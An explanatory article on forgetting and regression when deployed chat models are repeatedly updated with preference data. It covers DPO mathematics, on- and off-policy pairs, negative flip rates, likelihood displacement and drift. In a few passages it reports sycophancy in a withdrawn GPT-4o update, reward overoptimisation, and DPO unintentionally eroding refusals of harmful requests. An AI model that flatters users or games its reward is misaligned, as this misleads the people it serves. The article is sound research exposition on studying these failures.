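# Forgetting in deployed language models updated from preference data

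## Updating a deployed model from preference data: terms and measures

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model that its developer has trained further to answer requests. The developer usually replaces that model with a new version every few months or sooner. Each new version is trained partly on feedback from people who use the current one, such as which answers they rated badly or which of two answers they preferred. Most updates make the assistant better on average, but some also weaken abilities or habits that the earlier version had. Machine-learning researchers call this loss forgetting. The amount of forgetting seems to depend partly on whether the model itself or somebody else wrote the answers in the training data.

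### One update cycle

Suppose a company has just released version 7 of its assistant. It logs users' conversations, subject to privacy and safety filters, along with any ratings they leave. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer, but not what a better answer would have been. To find that out, the company picks some of the logged prompts, obtains two answers to each, and asks an annotator to compare them. This produces a preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer).

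Engineers train a candidate version on the pairs and on other data, then check it for problems. They run benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), have staff chat with it, and test how it handles dangerous requests. If the candidate passes these checks, they run an A/B test, in which a small random share of users get the candidate while the others keep version 7. If the results are good, the candidate becomes version 8, and conversations with version 8 supply the next round of data.

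OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar routine for ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The company released five major updates in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, often testing many small training changes separately before combining them into one candidate. For the April 2025 update, it also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a separate training signal. These ratings judge a single answer rather than compare two. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar routine at Meta for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

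Developers update a deployed model instead of training a new one on all the data mostly because of cost. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Models* that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, is far too expensive to repeat whenever some behaviour needs correcting. An update starts from the pre-trained model and changes it with a much smaller dataset.

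The word "update" covers two procedures. A developer can continue training version 7 from its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or go back to an earlier, more general model and repeat the later stages of training with refreshed data. OpenAI describes starting from a pre-trained base model, and Nie and colleagues start from Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta. A version 8 made that way is not trained from version 7's weights, so strictly speaking it can fail to relearn what version 7 learned but cannot forget it. Users would not notice the difference. "Regression" is a neutral term that covers both cases, meaning any respect in which a new version does worse than the one it replaces. Laboratory experiments on forgetting usually continue from the previous weights, which matters when comparing their results with reports from companies.

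### SFT, reward models, online RL and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate one given answer for each prompt. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of that answer. SFT doesn't need comparisons between answers, and it cannot use the information that one answer was worse than another.

A reward model does use it. This is a separate model, trained on preference pairs, which gives an answer a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, follow the common practice of tying scores to preferences through the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

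$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the scores are 3 and 2, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Only the difference matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would give the same result.

Online reinforcement learning (RL) puts such scores to work. The current model answers a prompt, a reward scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Then the altered model answers the next prompts. The usual aim is to find the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

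$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy that usually holds the weights the model had when training began. KL divergence, written $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one model's distribution over answers differs from another's, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so a model whose answers move away from these may get high scores for answers nobody likes. Raising the score beyond the point where it tracks people's preferences is called reward overoptimisation. Second,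 the penalty keeps the answers varied, because without it the model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

GRPO, a widely used online algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, whose best solution has a known form:

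$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the model:

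$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt and so share the same $Z(x)$, which drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, and asking for the model that makes the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, yields the DPO loss:

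$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The model in training has adjustable weights $\theta$ and assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ to the whole chosen answer. Training lowers the loss by raising the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

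The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin. It is $\beta$ times the difference between two gaps: the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer under the model, and the same gap under the reference model. At the first step the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6, the margin is $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1.0$ and the loss is about 0.31.

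The setting of $\beta$ makes a larger difference than its modest place in the formula suggests. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on preference training, sums it up: with a large $\beta$ the model stays close to the reference, and with a small one it is free to move away. The arithmetic bears him out. For the formula to give the annotator's choice a probability of 90%, the margin has to reach about 2.2. At $\beta = 0.5$ the model gets there once the odds of the chosen against the rejected answer have grown 81-fold over the reference model's. At $\beta = 0.1$ they must grow about 3.5 billion-fold. (That is less absurd than it sounds, since an answer may run to hundreds of tokens and a small shift on each one multiplies up.)

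The DPO loss has no separate penalty for distance. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model. The choice of reference therefore determines what the update should stay close to. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) says the reference is usually the initial checkpoint (saved copy) of the model in training, typically after SFT. For a deployed assistant, that checkpoint may be last month's version, which may have already lost some abilities.

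### Whose answers are in the pairs

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The current model suggests blotting the stain and dabbing it with cold water and dish soap. That answer is on-policy data because it comes from the model in training, in its current state. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model as a producer of answers.) A professional carpet cleaner writes that soap residue attracts dirt and recommends diluted white vinegar instead. This answer is off-policy data, which comes from any other source, including people, other models, and earlier versions of the same model. The version from two weeks ago would also have given the dish-soap advice, in a slightly chattier style. Its answer is strictly off-policy, but it is called near-policy because the current model could easily have produced it. Nie and colleagues also apply "near-policy"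 to prompts, which is reasonable because the prompt in a long conversation includes the assistant's own earlier replies and becomes outdated as they do.

The on-policy answer is useful because it exposes a mistake the model currently makes. The cleaner's answer adds something the model might not produce in a hundred thousand attempts, so ranking the model's own answers would not reveal it. Researchers use the term coverage for the extent to which training data include the answers a better model would give.

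On-policy data also become off-policy as the model changes during training. The standard DPO recipe in Rafailov and colleagues samples both answers from the reference model, has people label them, and then trains on the fixed set. Those pairs are on-policy at the first step. For example, the starting model might open its answer with a lecture on safety in 30 samples out of 100 and answer plainly in another 30, and a pair might mark the plain answer as chosen and the lecture as rejected. Halfway through training, the plain answer may appear in 65 samples out of 100 and the lecture in only 2. Each further pass over the pair then lowers the probability of an answer the model already rarely gives. The model may also have developed a new fault, such as curtness, that appears in none of the pairs.

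Rafailov and colleagues also allow for pairs that were off-policy from the start. Developers often want to reuse public preference datasets, whose answers came from another model. If that model is unavailable, they first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the model that produced the answers.

*SAIL* (2026) describes the same growing divergence in image generators, between a model that keeps changing and preference data collected beforehand. One remedy is to sample new answers from the current model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often this happens, using the number $s$ of training steps between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. Training is offline when $s$ is infinite and all the answers come from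 the starting model, online when $s = 1$ and they always come from the latest one, and semi-online in between. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with DPO on prompts from real ChatGPT users, and had a reward model pick the best and worst answer to each. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model judges answers head to head, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. Offline DPO raised that to 53.2%, refreshing every ten steps to 81.6%, and refreshing at every step to 83.1%. Refreshing every ten steps therefore gave nearly all of the benefit of refreshing at every step. These results measure only what the training aimed to improve, and other experiments are needed to show whether fresh answers also protect what it did not target.

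Updates to a deployed assistant can fall between offline and online training. If the company collects preference pairs from version 7 and trains version 8 on them in a single run, each update is offline, but the data is refreshed from one update to the next. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls such batch-by-batch methods only partially online.

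### What an update can lose

Wolfe's essay *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* attributes the difficulty of training a neural network on a sequence of tasks to forgetting the old tasks, since networks learn new ones readily enough. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. It happens because many abilities depend on the same weights, so a change that improves performance on new data can impair the others.

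Any remedy for forgetting must balance plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, against stability, the ability to keep what the model has already learned. Freezing the weights preserves everything the model has learned but prevents it from learning more. Replay, which mixes data from earlier training into a later update, eases this conflict but requires storing the earlier data and using computation to train on it again. Joint training, in which the model learns from all the datasets together, is the natural standard of comparison. Wolfe treats its result as the upper limit for methods that learn from the datasets in sequence.

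Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning in Transition* that successive revisions of a deployed model count as continual learning, because each round of training may erode what earlier rounds established. For example, a model can lose knowledge and skills after an update, so that it makes more errors in arithmetic or in programs it used to write correctly. When preference training causes the loss, researchers call it an alignment tax. Some of the loss may be "spurious forgetting", which is described in work that Hou and colleagues cite. In these cases, the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task, and further training can restore its performance.

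An update can also undo what a model learned from earlier preference data. An earlier round may have taught the model to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone, or to keep to the format a user asks for, and a later round on friendliness may weaken either behaviour. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark for models that have already had such training, where learning new tasks in sequence damaged general ability, instruction following and safety behaviour.

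Finally, the model can lose variety. If a user asks for ten opening lines for a story, the model may return ten good versions of the same line. A test that samples one answer per question and marks it right or wrong won't detect this loss, so it is the easiest of these losses to overlook. The KL penalty in online RL exists partly to prevent it.

An intended change of behaviour belongs in none of these groups. Suppose version 7 refused to discuss drug doses with anyone, and the developer decides that version 8 should answer ordinary questions about paracetamol. A test written for version 7 will count the new answers as failures to refuse, but the model has learned what the developer intended and the test is out of date. Chen and colleagues list drifting preferences among the things that such updates have to handle. Forgetting is the loss of something the developer still wants, so anyone measuring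 it must first specify what the developer wants to keep. One update can cause both an intended change and forgetting. For example, the training pairs used to train version 8 to answer questions about paracetamol may also make it answer questions about lethal doses.

### How to measure the loss

Take a benchmark of 100 questions on which both versions score 70%. The mean has not moved. Question by question, the picture may look like this:

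| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 60 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 20 |

The ten questions that went from right to wrong are negative flips, and the ten that went from wrong to right are positive flips. If the gains are in trivia and the losses are in refusing harmful requests, the model has become less safe even though its average accuracy is unchanged. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) therefore measures forgetting by negative flips instead of average accuracy.

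Published rates of negative flips differ in what they divide by. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studies image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as a share of all test items, which gives 10% in the example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old model got right, which gives 10 out of 70, or 14%. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, also report the negative flip impact, which is the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. In the example, this is 10 out of 30, or a third.

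Negative flips are common in real releases. When Sheng and Lu compared versions 2.5 and 3 of Qwen, a family of open models, the older version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while the newer one named the howler monkey. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for the worst combinations of update and task, and more negative flips when the overall gain was small. The highest rates should be discounted somewhat because some tasks, such as summarising dialogues, are scored on a continuous scale, where even a slight drop can count as a negative flip. These comparisons also cover whole new releases, which differ by far more than a round of preference training.

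*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found flips in text classifiers after even the slightest changes to training, so some flips mean very little. Cai and colleagues retrained two kinds of grammar parser, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. About 1.6% of words flipped from right to wrong, and those flips made up roughly a fifth of the new parsers' errors. An assistant that samples its answers may also get a question right once and wrong the next time without any update. Sheng and Lu avoid this by having each model always pick its most probable next token. A flip rate is therefore most informative alongside a baseline, ideally from a second training run that should have made no difference.

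When a model is updated several times, researchers repeat the same test after each update. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on performance at something the model learned earlier; a negative value means forgetting. If a model scores 92% on a refusal test just after the update that taught refusal, 94% after the next update and 90% after the last, backward transfer is minus 2 points. Wolfe describes a stricter measure that compares the final score with the best earlier score, which here gives minus 4 points.

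The reward margin is computed during DPO training and shows only that the model has separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones in the preference pairs. Lambert points out that the margin can widen while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The margin also does not measure how the model answers prompts outside the preference data, where forgetting would show up.

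KL divergence can be computed on any prompt, without knowing the right answer. Suppose the old model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and the new one refuses 60% and complies 40%. Averaging the log-ratio of old to new probabilities over the old model's behaviour gives

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23.$$

Averaging the log-ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old model's over the new model's behaviour gives a KL divergence of about 0.31. KL divergence is not symmetrical, so a reported value means little unless its direction is stated. It also does not distinguish damage from repair. The value is the same whether the request was for a nerve agent or for a cake recipe that the old model had been refusing by mistake. Sheng and Lu describe earlier findings as split on whether a larger KL divergence predicts more forgetting.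 In their own tests on released models, KL and related measures most often improved the prediction of negative flips on harder mathematics and on code, while on multiple-choice questions the new model's confidence predicted them better.

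## What the mathematics of repeated DPO updates predicts

Lambert points out that the reward margin can grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely. The gradient of the DPO loss shows how this happens, and how an update can change answers that are not in any of the preference pairs.

### What one DPO step changes

Write $m$ for the reward margin of a pair, so that the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The reference model is frozen, and its log-probabilities are therefore constants. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer, meaning the directions in which a change of weights raises each of them fastest. The gradient of the loss on the pair is then

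$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_c - g_r).$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with equal weight on each. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales both pushes. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 once the margin reaches 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the model has already separated contribute less to the update. The reference model affects the gradient only through this factor.

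The loss depends on the gap between the two answers and on nothing else about them. Adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves it unchanged. The table works through an example with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −22 | 2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −16 | −28 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Both fall | −24 | −36 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

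In the last row, the chosen answer is about 55 times less likely than before ($e^4$) and the rejected one about 1.2 million times less likely ($e^{14}$). The loss is the same as in the row above, where the chosen answer became more likely.

It may seem odd that a step which pushes the chosen answer up can lower it. The reason is that both answers depend on the same weights. A small training step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

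$$\text{chosen: } \|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2.$$

If $\|g_c\|^2$ is 4, $g_c \cdot g_r$ is 8 and $\|g_r\|^2$ is 22, the changes are −4 for the chosen answer and −14 for the rejected one, as in the last row of the table. A step on a single pair can lower the chosen answer's probability only if the rejected answer has the larger gradient and the two gradients point in similar directions.

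The log-probability of any third answer $z$, even one to an unrelated prompt, likewise changes in proportion to $g_z \cdot (g_c - g_r)$. If every prompt had its own weights, this product would be zero for answers to other prompts, and no update could cause forgetting. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) uses this kind of decomposition to trace how an update on one example changes a model's confidence on another, in models that handle both images and text.

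### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the chosen answer loses goes to other answers. In the example the amount is tiny, since an answer with log-probability −20 started with a probability of about two in a billion. The drop matters because similar answers tend to become less likely too.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

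Earlier work had attributed the displacement to long answers, multiple training examples or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by training models with DPO on a single prompt with single-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When "No" was the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B, a small open model, fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest. Versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability. In other cases the displacement was harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained included the same word in lower case or with a space in front.

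To pick a token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and takes its dot product with another list for each token, called the token's unembedding. Tokens with higher products are more likely. Razin and colleagues show that DPO on a pair of single-token responses changes the log-probability of any other token $z$ in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$, up to a term common to all such tokens, where $W_z$, $W_c$ and $W_r$ are the unembeddings of $z$, the chosen token and the rejected token.

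Suppose each word's unembedding has just two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "Yes" is $(1, 0)$, "No" is $(-1, 0)$ and "Never" is $(-2, 1)$. The direction from "Never" to "No" is $(1, -1)$, and its dot products with the unembeddings of "Yes", "No" and "Never" are 1, −1 and −3. If the model starts at 90% "No" and 5% for each of the others, adding twice this vector to the hidden embedding leaves it at 75% "Yes", 25% "No" and almost no "Never". "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving away from it also moves the model towards agreement.

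For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be their sums over the positions of the chosen and the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2.$$

This resembles the condition on the gradients above, and a high score predicts that the chosen answer will become less probable. The derivation greatly simplifies training by treating hidden embeddings as if they could be set directly, so much of the support for the prediction has to come from experiments. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by their score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs. The chosen answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed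 to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

Their most worrying result concerns models that were already fairly safe. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and marked refusals as better than compliance. Training with DPO on these pairs should have made the models refuse more often. Instead, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, and this shifted probability to compliance. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop, because the training did nothing to encourage helpfulness.

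A developer who updates a deployed assistant on its own answers may well meet the same problem, since a model that has learned to refuse will often refuse both times it answers a prompt. Razin and colleagues avoided the drop by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and keeping up to 15% also worked. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers prevented the drop too, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. All of these models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. DPO has improved general instruction-following in many other projects, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement there is often benign.

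### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the falling probability of chosen answers to what they call a squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as two names for one phenomenon. However, Razin and colleagues emphasize how similar the chosen and rejected answers are, while Ren and Sutherland emphasize how unlikely the rejected answer already is.

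The effect comes from the softmax function, which turns the model's score for each possible next token into a probability. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ pushes down the log-probability of token $r$. It lowers the score of $r$ by $\eta(1 - p_r)$ and raises the score of every other token $i$ by $\eta p_i$, where $p$ is the current probability. The likeliest token therefore gets the largest boost. This calculation takes a single large step, with $\eta = 2$, for four possible tokens:

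| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 29% |
| B | 30% | 21% | 59% |
| C | 9% | 4% | 12% |
| D | 1% | 0.05% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D frees only one percentage point, but A gains fifteen, mostly from B and C. Even if B was a good answer, it loses nearly a third of its probability in a step that did not involve it. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all three alternatives.

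The table shows only the downward push on the rejected answer. DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, and if the two answers were single tokens with independent scores, the chosen one would always gain probability. Real answers usually diverge after a few tokens. After that point, the rejected answer's tokens follow a prefix that never occurs in the chosen answer, so only the downward push acts there. Its effects can spread to other contexts through shared weights.

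This explains why off-policy rejected answers can do more damage. A rejected answer from another model may contain many tokens that the model being trained would hardly ever produce, like D in the table. According to Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), an on-policy rejected answer is more likely to lie where the model is confident, which weakens the squeeze. The abstract of *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* links the squeeze to an earlier observation that running off-policy DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely. On-policy pairs can also start to have this effect as training makes their rejected answers rare.

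DPO still updates the model on such pairs, even though the model already ranks the answers correctly. The margin starts at zero for every pair, so a rejected answer that the model would almost never give gets the same initial factor of 0.5 as a close competitor. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* calls these unlikely rejected answers easy negatives and finds that DPO's built-in weighting often reduces their influence too little, even when the loss on them is small.

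Several remedies follow from this account. Ren's thesis proposes adding the rejected answers to the supervised training that comes before DPO. This makes them more likely before DPO pushes them down, and in the thesis's experiments the other answers then lost probability more slowly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the squeeze to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the downward push makes errors grow fastest, and proposes an optimiser that penalises such curvature.

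The damaging pairs in the refusal experiment were on-policy, which complicates any rule that on-policy pairs are safer. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labeled pairs of answers from a range of other models, the chosen answers became more likely and refusals did not decline. The two findings are compatible if there are two separate risks: off-policy data may contain rejected answers the model would never give, and on-policy data from a confident model may contain two answers that are nearly the same. A developer would then need to check the pairs themselves, because knowing who wrote the answers would not be enough. No experiment described here varies the two risks independently, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

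### Repeated rounds in the ideal case

The last section gave the best solution to a single round of preference training: take the reference model's probability for an answer and multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If each round uses the previous model as its reference, and training finds the exact solution every time, the factors multiply. After $T$ rounds with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$, starting from a model $\pi_0$,

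$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\right).$$

In the idealised procedure, every earlier reward stays in the sum with its full weight, and the order of the rounds makes no difference. This is a mathematical result, and actual language models may behave differently.

Suppose a user asks for help with poisoning someone, and the starting model gives one of three answers: an unfriendly refusal, a friendly refusal, or friendly help. Round 1 gives both refusals a reward of 1, and round 2 gives both friendly answers a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, each reward multiplies an answer's probability by about 7.4 before rescaling.

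| | Curt refusal | Friendly refusal | Friendly compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| After round 1 | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| After round 2, with the round 1 model as reference | 18% | 65% | 18% |
| After round 2, with the starting model as reference | 8% | 31% | 61% |

Compliance rises from 8% to 18% in the second round, and a safety test would correctly show a regression. But the model has forgotten nothing, since friendly refusals are still 3.7 times as likely as friendly compliance, as they were after round 1. Compliance rises because friendliness is worth as much as refusal under the second reward, and the developer would have to change the rewards to prevent it.

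In the last row, the developer uses the original model as the reference in every round. This limits how far any one version can move from the original, but the exact solution then contains only the latest reward, so the model loses what it learned in round 1 unless the developer includes that round's data again. If the developer instead uses the latest model as the reference, nothing keeps the model close to the original over many rounds. For example, ten rounds of the same reward at $\beta = 0.5$ give the same result as a single round at $\beta = 0.05$.

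If exact solutions keep earlier rewards, forgetting in a series of updates with moving references must come from differences between real training and those solutions. One difference is that real training has a finite number of preference pairs. When a pair has a single label, with no disagreement between annotators, its loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. The length of training and the step size then do much of what $\beta$ does in the formula, which is to keep the model close to its reference.

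The formula also applies to every prompt, but training uses only those in the dataset. If the new reward is the same for every answer to a prompt, the exact solution leaves the model's answers to that prompt unchanged. The DPO loss doesn't enforce this for prompts outside the dataset because it has no term for them. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so the product $g_z \cdot (g_c - g_r)$ is seldom exactly zero, and the update changes the probabilities of answers to those prompts too. The next round uses the altered model as its reference, so it preserves these errors along with the rewards.

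### How small steps add up

A second idealised calculation shows how errors can accumulate even when each update looks small. It starts with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of 1, and each update moves the centre by 0.2 in the same direction. The KL divergence between two such curves whose centres are $d$ apart is $d^2/2$ nats (the unit when natural logarithms are used), so each update produces a curve that diverges from the previous one by 0.02 nats. After ten updates, the centre has moved by 2 and the divergence from the original curve is 2 nats, whereas the ten single-update divergences add up to only 0.2 nats.

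If ten updates each shift the model by 0.02 nats in the same direction, the total shift is 2 nats, because the total grows with the square of the number of steps when the shifts align. If each shift were at right angles to all the others, the total would be 0.2 nats. The shifts could align if a developer's users consistently prefer slightly longer or slightly more flattering answers. Comparing each version with its immediate predecessor would then show 0.02 nats each time, and the developer would have to compare against a fixed older version to see the 2 nats.

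The calculation uses bell curves rather than language models, so it can't predict how far a real series of updates drifts. *Retaining by Doing* finds that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, and one explanation for such results is that training on the model's own answers leads to solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model. Even if that holds for each update, the calculation shows that we can't infer that a long series of updates will end close to the original model.

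### Coverage and what online sampling adds

Besides weakening what the model knew, an update can fail to find the answers that people would like best. Song and colleagues study when this happens in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). They prove that offline methods such as DPO can be sure of reaching the best model only under a demanding condition called global coverage. It requires a single number $C$ such that, for every model $\pi$ that training might produce, every prompt and every answer,

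$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)} \le C,$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that supplied the answers in the data. Some conceivable model gives any particular answer with certainty. If the data source would produce that answer once in a billion attempts, $C$ has to be at least a billion. For online RL, Song and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough, in which the ratio has to be bounded only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

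A small calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 49.5% of the time each and answer C 1% of the time. The preference pairs compare A with B, and annotators prefer A nine times out of ten. Consider two models that fit these preferences:

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 89.1% | 9.9% | 1% | 0.4 nats |
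| Model 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 3.9 nats |

Both models prefer A to B by nine to one, so they have the same DPO loss on these pairs. But Model 2 gives answer C most of the time, and no annotator has seen C. The reference model doesn't prevent this, because the DPO loss uses its probabilities only for the answers in the pairs. An online method samples from the current model, so C appears in the samples as soon as it becomes common, and Model 2 incurs a large KL penalty.

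Sampling alone does not show whether C is good, because in this comparison the reward model is trained on the same offline pairs and its score for C is a guess. The requirements on the data are looser because the KL penalty keeps the model near the reference.

Song and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to existing preference pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples from the current model. These samples need no labels, so the method requires no new annotators or separate reward model, but it must generate text during training. For a deployed assistant, HyPO would directly discourage drift only on the prompts the developer samples.

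Online sampling can also miss rare answers. Suppose the current model gives the vinegar advice for wine stains once in 100,000 attempts. A developer who samples eight answers per prompt has less than a one in 10,000 chance of seeing it, and would need about 69,000 samples for an even chance. The model also learns rare answers more slowly. In online RL, the average push on an answer is proportional to how often the model gives it, so an equally good answer that the model gives 30% of the time gets 30,000 times the push. Training on similar answers can still make the rare one more likely through shared weights, but this isn't guaranteed.

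Training on an answer from outside the model avoids the wait. SFT raises the score of a target token with probability $p$ in proportion to $1 - p$, so even the first update is close to maximum strength for a token the model almost never produces. Strong updates on unfamiliar tokens also put the model's other abilities at greater risk, which is the basic reason to consider mixing the two kinds of data.

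### Training in sequence or together

The calculations so far cover repeated rounds of the same kind of training, but developers also alternate between kinds, for example by adding new skills with SFT after a round of DPO. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that training on one objective and then the other can leave a model permanently short of the best trade-off between the two.

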